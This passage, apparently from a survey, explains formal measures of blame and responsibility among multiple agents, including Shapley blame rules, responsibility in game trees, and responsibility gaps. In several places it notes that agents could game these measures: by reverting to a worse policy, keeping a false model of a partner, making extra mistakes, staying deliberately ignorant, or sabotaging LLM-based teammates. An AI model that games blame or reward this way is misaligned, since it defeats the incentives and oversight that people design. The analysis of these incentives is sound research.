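All five methods assign blame based only on results. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, one driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the resulting crash, while the other could probably have avoided it by speeding. The driver who obeyed the law deserves more blame if only results count. They see their approach as a complement to one based on rules and duties.

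### Why a better policy can increase an agent's Shapley share

The Shapley value lacks performance monotonicity, so an agent can get more blame for doing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team's reward is

- 0 if both choose 0;
- 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0;
- 0.9 in all other cases.

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team gets 0, which is 2 less than it could have got. Either agent could have prevented the whole loss by choosing 2, so the Shapley value gives each a blame of 1.

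Now agent 1 switches to 1 while agent 2 still chooses 0. The team gets 0.9, so its loss falls to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer help, because the reward is 0.9 whatever agent 2 does. Only agent 1 could recover the loss, by choosing 2, so agent 1 gets all the blame. The switch improves the team's result by 0.9 but raises agent 1's blame from 1 to 1.1.

The same thing happens under any rule with efficiency, symmetry and invariance. Efficiency and symmetry require the loss of 2 to be divided equally. After the switch, agent 2 gets no blame because of invariance, so efficiency requires agent 1 to bear the whole loss of 1.1. No rule can therefore combine these three properties with performance monotonicity.

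| Rule | Blame of agents 1 and 2 when both choose 0 | Blame after agent 1 switches to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Banzhaf | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Marginal contribution | 2 and 2 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Average participation | 1 and 1 | 0.73 and 0 |

Under marginal contribution, agent 1's blame falls after the improvement, but the total blame before the improvement is twice the loss. Agent 1's blame also falls under average participation in this example, but this is guaranteed only if the same agents are pivotal before and after the change. If the reward were 0.1 instead of 0.9, agent 1's blame under average participation would rise from 1 to 1.27.

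### Experiments

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the five rules in two simulated environments. In the first, two agents control the same figure on an 8-by-8 grid. Agent 1 chooses the moves but misjudges how bad some cells are. Agent 2 can override a move for a penalty of 0.05, and plans its interventions with a model of agent 1 that may be wrong. The team does best when the model is right. Marginal contribution and average participation also gave agent 2 the least blame when the model was right, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. An agent that only wanted to reduce its blame under either of these last two rules would therefore have been better off with a false model of its partner.

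The second environment tests coordination. Four agents move through a graph and choose between an upper and a lower level at every step. They have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. At each of the first four steps, the team gains 1 if the agents on the lower level have enough total weight, and loses 1 otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. The rules assign the following total blame, as a percentage of the team's loss:

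| Weight needed | Fewest agents needed | Shapley | Banzhaf | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 400% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 100% | 125% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 9 | 3 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| 10 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Under marginal contribution, each of the four agents bears blame for the whole loss when one agent is enough to prevent it. When at least two are needed, none of them bears any blame, because nobody could have improved the result alone. Total blame under average participation also falls quickly as more agents are needed, because fewer groups could have made a difference.

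An investigator applying these rules may have only an estimate of the agents' policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a method Blackstone-consistent if this uncertainty never raises an agent's blame. The name refers to the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. Shapley values computed from a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame. A more cautious method caps each agent's blame at its lowest Shapley share under any plausible policies. It never assigns an agent too much blame, but it leaves more of the loss unassigned as the uncertainty grows.

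Among the cautious versions of the rules, average participation stayed closest to its result when the policies are known. The cautious Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned none, even at fairly low levels of uncertainty.

The cautious Shapley value also takes longer to compute. It took about 92 seconds in the coordination environment, compared with about 2 seconds for the ordinary version. Both require solving a planning problem for every group of agents, and the number of groups grows from 15 with four agents to more than a million with 20.

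### Dividing all the blame or only some of it

A rule that never blames anyone has every property in Triantafyllou and colleagues' table except efficiency, but it doesn't identify who contributed to the loss. They also warn that blaming agents too little encourages bad behavior. Both points support assigning substantial blame, but not necessarily for the whole loss.

The case for dividing all of the blame among the agents is strongest when someone has to pay damages. Under joint and several liability, a defendant who has paid the full damages may try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern expect degrees of blameworthiness to matter at that stage, where the shares have to add up to the whole. They cite Ferey and Dehez (2016), who applied the Shapley value to cases in which the damage from each act depends on earlier acts, and found that the results fit some of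 the existing case law.

The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group can be responsible for something without each member having a definite share of the responsibility. He compared this to a stew, whose flavor comes from how the ingredients combine, so no particular amount of it can be credited to any one ingredient. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that in such cases Cooper would probably reject efficiency, the requirement that the members' shares of blame add up to the group's total.

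Efficiency can make blame less effective at improving agents' behavior, which matters to developers who use such shares to train AI systems. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses the Shapley value to divide a team's reward among agents based on language models. It argues that an agent cannot raise its own share by sabotaging the others, because sabotage leaves less reward to divide. That argument does not carry over to dividing a loss. In the two-agent game, agent 1 can reduce its blame from 1.1 to 1 by going back to the worse policy.

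Agents might also reduce their responsibility for a bad outcome by making more mistakes. An action has a degree of responsibility of 1 if changing it alone would have prevented the outcome, but if the agent would have had to change two actions together, each has a degree of only 1/2. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes a family of rules under which an agent cannot lower its degree by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. The paper uses Alechina and colleagues' method as a baseline.

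But rules that give agents better incentives can assign the fishermen little or no blame. Suppose again that only a group of at least 91 could have saved the fish. Marginal contribution gives every fisherman 0, like the individual degree of blameworthiness. Average participation gives all 100 together less than two billionths of a billionth of the loss, because so few possible groups have 91 or more members. Of the five rules, only the Shapley value assigns them a noticeable amount of blame, so it is the better choice for harms that only a large group could have prevented. Marginal contribution is better for training an agent whose partners' policies are fixed.

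## How is responsibility graded when agents act in turn?

Suppose three victims of a car accident urgently need first aid. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can save one victim. The first bystander has to decide without knowing what the others will do, while the fourth can see how many victims still need help. If the first two walk past, the last two cannot save everyone.

The fishermen and the committee members chose without seeing each other's choices. When agents act in turn, later agents may know what earlier ones did, and an early move can remove options or create new ones. Shi (2023) notes in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* that counterfactual responsibility is relatively simple to extend to this setting, but "seeing-to-it" responsibility, which an agent has for ensuring an outcome, is not.

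### Forward, strategic and causal responsibility

Baier and colleagues, who use the bystander example, first define when a group is responsible for an event E and then divide the responsibility among its members. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Forward responsibility:** The group has a strategy that is certain to prevent E.
- **Strategic backward responsibility:** E has happened, and at some point along the actual play the group had a strategy that was certain to prevent it, given what the group knew then.
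- **Causal backward responsibility:** E has happened, and the group could have prevented it if the other players' strategies and Nature's choices had stayed the same.

In each case, the condition must not hold for any smaller part of the group. Members of a group pool their information, so each knows what the others have seen and done.

A game with three players shows how the definitions differ. Player 1 chooses between mode A and mode B. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each pick heads or tails without seeing the other's pick. In mode B, Nature tosses a coin, and player 3 sees the result before picking heads or tails. E happens if player 3's pick differs from player 2's pick in mode A, or from the coin in mode B.

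No player alone can guarantee preventing E. Players 1 and 3 can do it together, because player 1 can choose mode B and player 3 can then copy the coin. Players 2 and 3 can too, by agreeing on a side in mode A and copying the coin in mode B. These two pairs are therefore the groups with forward responsibility.

Now suppose player 1 chooses mode A, player 2 picks heads and player 3 picks tails. Player 3 could have prevented E by picking heads, but had no way of knowing that. Player 3 alone is therefore causally but not strategically responsible. The strategically responsible groups are the same two pairs as before. In mode B, player 3 sees the coin before choosing. If player 3 then picks the wrong side, player 3 alone is strategically responsible.

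Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value to calculate individual shares, with v(S) = 1 if S contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise. Player 3 belongs to both pairs with forward responsibility and completes one of them in four of the six possible orders, so its share is 2/3. Players 1 and 2 each complete a pair in one order, so each has a share of 1/6. Each cell in the table lists the shares of players 1, 2 and 3.

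| What happened | What would have happened in the other mode | Forward | Strategic | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A, heads and tails | Player 3 would have copied the coin | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Mode A, heads and tails | Player 3 would have picked the wrong side | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Mode B, coin heads, player 3 tails | Players 2 and 3 would both have picked heads | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

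The first two rows describe the same moves, but player 1's causal share is 1/3 in one and 0 in the other. The share depends on what player 3 would have done in mode B, which did not occur. A record of the moves is therefore not enough to determine causal responsibility. Baier and colleagues reply that many stories naturally determine the players' strategies, as a context does in a causal model.

They also prove that, with perfect recall, a group is forward responsible for E exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every play that ends in E, and no smaller group does.

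### The bystanders and the marksmen

Any three of the four bystanders could save all the victims, so each has a forward share of 1/4. Suppose that only the first bystander helps and the others would not have helped whatever anyone else did. Two more helpers were needed, so the second, third and fourth bystanders each have a causal share of 1/3. But if the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third could have saved both remaining victims by helping. The third's causal share then rises to 2/3, and the second's and fourth's shares fall to 1/6 each.

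Baier and colleagues' figure for strategic responsibility is less convincing. They consider a play in which only the first and third of the four bystanders help, and they assign a strategic share of 1 to the fourth, who knew she could save the last victim. But when the second bystander's turn came, the second and third could together have guaranteed a rescue. That pair also meets the definition, so the shares should be 2/3 for the fourth bystander and 1/6 each for the second and third. The link between forward and strategic responsibility confirms this. The first three bystanders are forward responsible, so some group among them, which excludes the fourth, must be strategically responsible for this play. The corrected figures give the third bystander a positive share even though he helped.

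Strategic and causal shares differ more clearly in the case of a firing squad where one of ten marksmen has a live bullet. Each marksman has a strategic share of 1/10, because none of them knows who has the live bullet and only all ten together could be certain of sparing the prisoner. The marksman with the live bullet has a causal share of 1. These shares match Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame and responsibility, respectively, for the same case.

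The two approaches differ on Suzy and Billy. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* reports a causal share of 1/2 for each, whereas Billy's degree of responsibility in the finer causal model is 0. Baier and colleagues object that this 0 depends on supposing that Billy throws and misses, which a player cannot choose to do. They compare Suzy and Billy to two assassins who shoot at the same time, and would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrives first.

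Unlike the Shapley value, Chockler and Halpern's formula uses only the smallest set of changes. In the three-player game, it would give each player a forward degree of 1/2, because each belongs to a responsible pair. The Shapley value also reflects the fact that player 3 belongs to both pairs. But Baier and colleagues intend their shares only for comparing players within one game, not different plays or models.

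Checking whether a particular group is responsible in any of the three senses takes polynomial time, but computing an individual's Shapley share is harder.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) avoid assumptions about what other agents would have done, to stop agents from "dodging" responsibility by claiming that the harm would probably have happened anyway.

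Heitzig and Hiller's game trees contain two kinds of uncertainty. At a probability node, each possible result has a known probability. At an ambiguity node, several results are possible but nobody can justify assigning probabilities to them, as when climate models disagree. They also treat the free choices of agents outside the group as ambiguity. A scenario ζ specifies how every ambiguity turns out, how every agent outside the group would act at each point, and, if the group cannot tell which state it is in, the true state.

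Heitzig and Hiller propose four graded measures of backward responsibility. Each assigns a number to every choice a that the group made at a point v, where va is the point the choice leads to. Let ℓ(v, σ, ζ) be the probability of the undesirable outcome from v onward if the group follows strategy σ in scenario ζ.

- **Guaranteed likelihood:** γ(va) − γ(v), where γ(v) is the lowest value of ℓ over all strategies and scenarios. This is how much the choice raised the best-case probability of harm.
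- **Worst case:** μ(va) − μ(v), where μ(v) is the lowest probability of harm that the group can guarantee not to exceed. To find it, one takes the highest ℓ over all scenarios for each strategy and then picks the strategy with the lowest result.
- **Risk-taking:** ρ(v, a), the largest value of ω(va, ζ) − ω(v, ζ) over all scenarios, where ω(v, ζ) is the lowest ℓ the group could achieve if it knew the scenario.
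- **Negligence:** ρ(v, a) minus the lowest ρ of any choice available at v.

If the group cannot distinguish several states, the worst-case measure uses the highest μ(va) among them. A group's backward responsibility is the sum of these numbers over all the choices it made. For comparison, Heitzig and Hiller include a measure of strict causation. It is 1 if one of the group's choices made the undesirable outcome certain when it had not been before, and 0 otherwise.

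Forward responsibility is usually the most that any available choice could add to backward responsibility. For risk-taking, it is instead the most that the group's choice of strategy could change the probability of harm in any one scenario.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) shows with an example how far the measures can differ. A self-driving car approaches a deer. Swerving avoids a crash with a known probability, say 0.4. Continuing straight ahead leads to a crash only if the deer stays where it is, and nobody can assign a probability to that.

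| Choice | Crash probability if the deer moves | Crash probability if it stays | Guaranteed likelihood | Worst case | Risk-taking | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Continue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Continuing has a best-case crash probability of 0, whereas swerving raises it to 0.6. Swerving has the lower worst-case probability, 0.6 instead of 1. The risk of swerving is 0.6 because continuing would have been safe if the deer moved. The risk of continuing is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 because swerving would have reduced the crash probability from 1 to 0.6 if the deer stayed. A car that minimized its responsibility would therefore swerve under the worst-case measure and continue under the other three.

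None of these numbers depends on what the deer does or whether the car crashes. All of Heitzig and Hiller's measures exclude this kind of luck, so an agent can have backward responsibility for a harm that never occurred.

### Two countries and a climate tipping point

Heitzig and Hiller (2019) give an example with two countries in their talk *Measures of individual and groupwise ex-post and ex-ante responsibility*. Country A emits either 4 or 2 units of greenhouse gas. Country B sees this and then emits either 6 or 3 units. The total determines the probability that a part of the climate system passes a tipping point. The talk's backward figures correspond to the later risk-taking measure, and the other columns come from applying the formulas above to the same tree.

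| A emits | B emits | Total | Probability of tipping | B, all four measures | A, guaranteed likelihood | A, worst case | A, risk-taking | A, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The measures agree about country B because it moves last and knows what A has done. Low emissions would certainly prevent tipping, so B's responsibility for high emissions is the resulting probability of tipping.

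Country A has to choose without knowing how B will respond. A's high emissions do not guarantee any harm, because B could still keep the total at 7. A's responsibility is therefore 0 under the guaranteed-likelihood measure. In the worst case, B emits 6 units whatever A does, and A's high emissions raise the probability of tipping from 0.5 to 1.

The risk-taking measure also covers scenarios in which B's choice depends on A's. If B would copy A, tipping is certain if A's emissions are high and impossible if they are low, so A's risk from high emissions is 1. But B might do the opposite and emit 6 units only if A emits 2. In that scenario, A's low emissions raise the probability of tipping from 0 to 0.5. A therefore has a responsibility of 0.5 even if both countries keep their emissions low. The talk puts a question mark next to this figure. The negligence measure subtracts this unavoidable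 0.5.

If country B could not see country A's choice, only the scenarios in which B does the same thing whatever A chooses would remain. Country A's responsibility under the risk-taking measure would fall from 1 to 0.5 for high emissions and from 0.5 to 0 for low emissions. Country B's responsibility for high emissions would be 1 whatever A had done, because B would have to allow for the possibility that A's emissions were high too.

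When both countries choose high emissions, each has a responsibility of 1 under the risk-taking measure, and so does the pair treated as one group, so these numbers are not shares of a total. Dividing responsibility in proportion to emissions would give A 40 percent and B 60 percent. Heitzig and Hiller reject that method partly because harm does not rise in proportion to emissions. In this example, raising emissions from 5 units to 7 makes no difference, but raising them from 7 to 10 makes tipping certain.

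The talk then adds a second climate model, with tipping probabilities of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.25 for the four rows of the table. Neither country knows which model is right. If A emits 2 units and B emits 6, B's responsibility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because B's choice makes a difference of 0.75 under the second model. The risk-taking measure uses the larger difference even if the first model turns out to be correct.

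### The choice to remain ignorant

Agents who act several times can sometimes learn more before making an important choice. Heitzig and Hiller describe a simplified version of humanity's position around the 1970s. Greenhouse gas emissions could affect the climate, but it was unclear whether the danger was global warming or an ice age. High emissions were harmful if the danger was warming, and low emissions were harmful if it was an ice age.

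If humanity had no way to find out which level of emissions was safe, its responsibility is 0 under the worst-case measure, whichever level it chose, because either choice could have led to disaster. If it could have done research first but guessed instead, its responsibility is 1 under this measure, even if the guess was right, because research would have made it possible to rule out the harm. The risk-taking measure also gives 1 in this case.

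The negligence measure gives humanity a score of 0 for skipping the research and guessing, even if the guess was wrong. Skipping the research carries no risk under this formula, because the right choice is still available in every scenario. By the time humanity has to guess, both options are equally risky, so neither counts as negligent. An agent could avoid responsibility under this measure by deliberately remaining ignorant.

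### Eleven axioms

Heitzig and Hiller compare the measures by means of axioms, which are properties that someone might want a measure to have. All five measures meet some basic ones, such as treating all agents alike. The measures differ on these eleven:

| Axiom | Strict causation | Guaranteed likelihood | Worst case | Risk-taking | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive choices by one agent count the same as one combined choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
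| It makes no difference whether an unknown fact is settled just before or just after a choice | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A larger group never has less responsibility than a smaller group within it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ruling out a possibility never increases forward responsibility | – | No | No | Yes | No |
| If agents' choices are the only uncertainty, some group is responsible for any avoidable harm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
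| Every group has a strategy that is certain to avoid backward responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forward responsibility never exceeds the backward responsibility that the group could incur | – | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent who can make a difference has full forward responsibility, even if it fears that it can't | – | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent who can't make a difference, but doesn't know this, has full forward responsibility | – | No | No | Yes | Yes |
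| An agent who breaks a window has full backward responsibility, even if it thought someone might already have broken it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent who tries to shoot someone has full backward responsibility, even if the gun turns out not to be loaded | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The guaranteed-likelihood, risk-taking and negligence measures each meet seven of the eleven axioms, and the worst-case measure meets five. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that no measure clearly outperforms the others. Counting axioms would not show which measure is best, because some axioms are more important than others and a few are questionable. For example, it may be a mistake to treat two successive choices as one, because someone who ignores a heart attack victim, gets a second chance to help and still walks away has arguably failed twice.

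Some of the axioms are also hard to satisfy together. In the emissions example, suppose that A emits 4 units and B emits 3. Under the risk-taking measure, A has a responsibility of 1 because B might have emitted 6. The two countries as a group have a responsibility of 0 because together they kept the probability of tipping at 0. Holding agents responsible for risks that did not materialize therefore makes it difficult to ensure that adding agents to a group never reduces its responsibility.

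An election illustrates the last few axioms. Suppose Mr. B wins 11–0 and his victory is undesirable. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of his supporters a degree of responsibility of 1/6. The risk-taking and negligence measures give each supporter 1, even if a poll had predicted a landslide, because the other ten might have split 5–5. The other three measures give each voter 0, because no single vote can guarantee either result.

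The two stricter measures give different results when a third candidate is added and abstentions are allowed. A voter who wants to stop Mr. B can no longer be sure which opponent to support. The risk-taking measure now assigns each of the eleven voters a responsibility of 1 however they vote, and the negligence measure assigns each of them 0, so neither distinguishes Mr. B's supporters from his opponents.

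### Why no measure can meet every axiom

Hiller and colleagues prove that some of these conflicts are unavoidable. In their example, two self-driving cars approach each other and must each move to one side. They crash unless both move to their own right or both move to their own left. Car 2 moves after car 1 but does not know which side car 1 has chosen.

Three principles seem reasonable for grading car 2's choice. The choice should count for 0 if it was certain to lead to safety and every alternative was certain to lead to a crash. It should count for 1 if it was certain to lead to a crash and every alternative was certain to lead to safety. It should count the same in situations that car 2 cannot tell apart. No grading can satisfy all three principles. If car 1 has gone right, car 2's moving right must count for 0 by the first principle. If car 1 has gone left, the same choice must count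 for 1 by the second. But car 2 cannot tell which way car 1 has gone, so the third principle requires the same number in both cases.

A similar result holds for responsibility as a whole. Any measure that treats indistinguishable situations alike either holds some agents responsible whatever they do or leaves no group responsible for some avoidable harms. The risk-taking measure has the first problem and the negligence measure has the second. The guaranteed-likelihood measure avoids both, but only by making an agent's responsibility depend on facts the agent could not have known.

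The choice between the risk-taking and negligence measures therefore depends partly on which error is worse. A designer who wants to prevent agents from making excuses might accept unavoidable responsibility. The negligence measure is easier to defend for judging or punishing an agent after the event, because it always assigns a responsibility of 0 to an agent that takes the least risky option at every step.

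### Repeated choices

Heitzig and Hiller's measures add up an agent's responsibility for its successive choices, so the total can exceed 1. In an example from their 2019 talk, an agent makes a wrong choice that leads to a bad outcome with probability 0.9. Otherwise it gets a second chance, and then perhaps a third. The first two wrong choices each add 0.9 and the last adds 1, for a total of 2.8.

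Hiller and colleagues look for a better way to combine the numbers r₁, …, rₙ for a group's individual choices. The average stays between 0 and 1, but an agent can lower it by making additional harmless choices. The maximum ignores everything except the worst choice. They recommend what they call the modified product:

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ).

Each new choice raises an agent's total responsibility by the choice's own value multiplied by the difference between 1 and the current total. For example, the operator of a large machine might ignore a warning even though continuing has a 90 percent chance of causing irreversible damage. Ignoring the warning once gives a responsibility of 0.9. Ignoring it again adds 0.9 of the remaining 0.1, which makes 0.99. Repairing the machine afterwards leaves the total unchanged.

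They prove that the modified product is the only rule for combining numbers between 0 and 1 that has four properties:

- The total is a linear function of each number when the others stay fixed.
- The order of the choices, and which member of the group made them, does not matter.
- A choice that counts for 0 leaves the total unchanged.
- A single choice that counts for 1 makes the total 1.

The last property is questionable for an agent that keeps acting. Once the agent's responsibility reaches 1, further harmful choices cannot increase it, whereas a sum would keep rising. Hiller and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent choices as a topic for future work, but the second property rules this out.

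### Responsibility inside a software system

More recent work applies these ideas to software that has failed a test. A transition system is a set of states with arrows showing which states can follow which. Engineers use model-checking tools to look for a run, or path through the states, that violates a requirement. Such a run can be very long, which makes the mistake hard to find. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how responsible each state is for the failure.

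The method treats states as players. To test a group of states, it starts from the run that failed. Every state on that run outside the group must lead to the same next state as before, while states in the group may lead to any of their possible next states. The group gets a value of 1 if choices at its states can guarantee that the system meets the requirement, and 0 otherwise. Each state's share of responsibility is its Shapley value, computed from these group values.

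The run does not show what the system would have done in states it never reached, so those states need separate treatment. The optimistic version assumes that they would have helped to meet the requirement, while the pessimistic version assumes that those outside the group would have worked against it.

Suppose a robot goes from junction 1 to junction 2, then onto a ramp where it can no longer stop, and falls down the stairs. At junction 2 it could have taken a safe exit. At junction 1 it could have gone to junction 3, which has one safe exit and one that leads to the stairs.

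| State | Optimistic share | Pessimistic share |
|---|---|---|
| Junction 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Junction 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Junction 3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 |

In the optimistic version, a different turn at either junction 1 or junction 2 would have been enough to prevent the fall. In the pessimistic version, a different turn at junction 1 would have helped only if the robot had also taken the safe exit at junction 3, so junction 2 has the largest share of responsibility. The ramp has no share in either version because the robot had no alternative there, even though it was the last state before the fall.

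The optimistic version is easier to compute but less informative. It gives a positive share only to states on the run, and for requirements of the form "this must never happen", it gives all the responsible states the same share. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) show in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* that optimistic shares are computable in polynomial time for these requirements and for those of the form "this must happen eventually". For the pessimistic version, even deciding whether a state has a positive share is NP-complete.

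Their paper also presents an algorithm that finds the responsible states by starting with a coarser description of the system and gradually refining it. It can be several orders of magnitude faster for large models with few responsible states. They located an error in a model of a medical laboratory by combining the algorithm with a method for grouping states.

*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) assigns responsibility to actors, each of which may control many states, because individual states are often too small a unit to be useful. In one of its examples, Alice can route a train to a certain place by herself, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. Bob and Charlie therefore each have less responsibility than Alice.

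These transition systems have no probabilities, and the measures do not account for what an actor knew or believed. The measures are therefore better suited to finding faults than to judging an agent's choices. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* includes probabilities and assigns responsibility to individual players.

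## Can a bad outcome leave nobody responsible?

Suppose a committee of three votes by secret ballot on a harmful proposal, which passes if at least two members vote yes. All three vote yes. None of them could have stopped the proposal alone, so if people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, nobody is responsible for it. A bad outcome for which no individual is responsible under a given definition is called a responsibility gap.

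### Preventing an outcome and ensuring it

In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) study games in which all agents act once and at the same time. They call a group of agents blamable for an outcome φ if φ occurred and the group had a joint action that would have prevented φ whatever the other agents did. Later papers call this counterfactual responsibility. For a single agent in a game tree, it is the same as Baier and colleagues' strategic backward responsibility.

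Seeing-to-it responsibility instead requires that the agent made the outcome certain. The outcome must also have been avoidable, since otherwise people could be responsible for the fact that 1 + 1 = 2.

One of Naumov and Tao's examples shows the difference. A man whom the law bars from owning a gun keeps one unlocked, and his young grandson finds it and kills another child. The man is counterfactually responsible for the death because he could have prevented it by locking the gun away. He did not see to it that the child died, since leaving the gun out could also have ended harmlessly. He did see to it that he broke the law, since having the gun at all was illegal.

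Counterfactual responsibility, like the blame assigned by Triantafyllou and colleagues' rules, can fall on a driver who obeyed the law. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a driver who brakes at a yellow light and is hit by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. Only the driver who braked is counterfactually responsible.

### Gaps and diffusion in a small vote

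In the secret ballot, no member is responsible under either definition, because no single vote can guarantee that the proposal passes or fails. This is true even if the vote is 2–1. Each yes vote then has a degree of responsibility of 1, but Chockler and Halpern's formula can take the other votes as they were, whereas a strategy has to work however the others vote. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives the example of a dean who hands an unpopular decision to such a committee. The committee's members are never individually responsible for the result, but the dean is, because the dean could have decided alone.

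Now suppose the proposal needs all three votes. Each member could have blocked it, so if it passes, all three are counterfactually responsible. When more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome, this is called diffusion of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov consider it undesirable because the agents can blame one another, or each can leave it to the others to act.

If the members vote openly and in turn, even the original majority rule can lead to a gap or diffusion. The table lists every way the proposal can pass.

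| A's vote | B's vote | C's vote | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Nobody |
| Yes | No | Yes | C |
| No | Yes | Yes | B and C |

If A and B both vote yes, the proposal has already passed when C votes. A could not have been sure of stopping it by voting no, because B and C might both have voted yes. Nor could B, because C might have voted yes. But if A votes no, B can defeat the proposal by also voting no, and if B votes yes, C can still defeat it.

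### Responsibility voids and cooperation

In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Braham and van Hees discuss committee decisions for which no member is individually morally responsible. Their account requires a reasonable alternative with a higher avoidance potential, but that alternative need not be certain to work. In the secret ballot, a no vote never helps to pass the proposal, so every yes voter is responsible under this account and there is no void.

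A void can still arise when none of an agent's options is better than the others. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires each team to present a woman and a man in the same color. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colors and are out of the competition. No dancer's choice of color could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is counterfactually responsible. Braham and van Hees's account does not remove this void, because the three colors were equally good choices for each dancer.

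Hein Duijf's reply, *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* (2018), distinguishes competitive situations from cooperative ones, in which people ask what "we" should do rather than what "I" should do. Duijf argues that competitive situations have no voids, so voids can occur only in cooperative ones. The dancers' situation is cooperative because they all wanted to match and lacked only an agreed plan.

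Choosing in turn would also close the dancers' gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. But choosing in turn cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, because a strategy that works without knowing the others' choices still works when the agent knows some of them.

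### Seeing to it in a game tree

Shi uses a real procedure from Montana to examine seeing-to-it responsibility in game trees. When a prisoner asks for clemency, the state's Board of Pardons either denies the request, which ends the matter, or recommends clemency, and the Governor decides.

Shi criticizes two existing definitions of seeing to it that an outcome occurs in such a game. Under the strategic definition, an agent sees to an outcome by adopting a plan that guarantees it. But if the Board denies the request, nobody can observe what the Governor had planned, and holding the Governor responsible for a mere plan would amount to punishing a thought. Under the achievement definition, an agent sees to an outcome by removing the last possibility of a different one. A doctor who neglects a dying patient for six days and provides a guaranteed cure on the seventh would then get credit for ensuring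 the patient's survival, although the patient could have died at any time before that.

Shi's definition combines the two ideas. Let win(a, φ) be the set of points in the game from which agent a can guarantee φ. One finds it by working backward from the end points where φ is true. A point where a moves belongs to the set if at least one of the next points does, and a point where someone else moves belongs to it if all of the next points do. For a play that ends in φ:

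- Agent a is counterfactually responsible if some point on the play is in win(a, ¬φ).
- Agent a is responsible for seeing to φ if every point on the play is in win(a, φ) and a made the move that removed the last possibility of ¬φ.

| What happens | Result | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board denies | Prison | Nobody | Board |
| Board recommends, Governor refuses | Prison | Governor | Governor |
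| Board recommends, Governor grants | Release | Board and Governor | Nobody |

Each definition alone leaves a gap in this game, but using both closes it. Shi proves that the two together leave no gap in any game tree with two agents, provided the outcome was avoidable. One of the agents must have made the move that removed the last alternative. If that agent could guarantee the outcome throughout the game, it saw to the outcome. If at some point it could not, the other agent could have prevented the outcome from that point on and is counterfactually responsible.

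The proof fails with three agents. In 2014, a member of Montana's legislature introduced a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. Suppose the Legislature rejects the bill and the Board then denies the request. The prisoner stays in prison, and nobody is responsible under either definition. The Board no longer counts as having seen to this outcome, because it could not guarantee it at the start of the game, when the bill might still have passed. This is a questionable reason to excuse the Board, because once the bill had failed, the Board had the same power and made the same decision as in the case without the bill. In fact, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.

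### Responsibility for a gap

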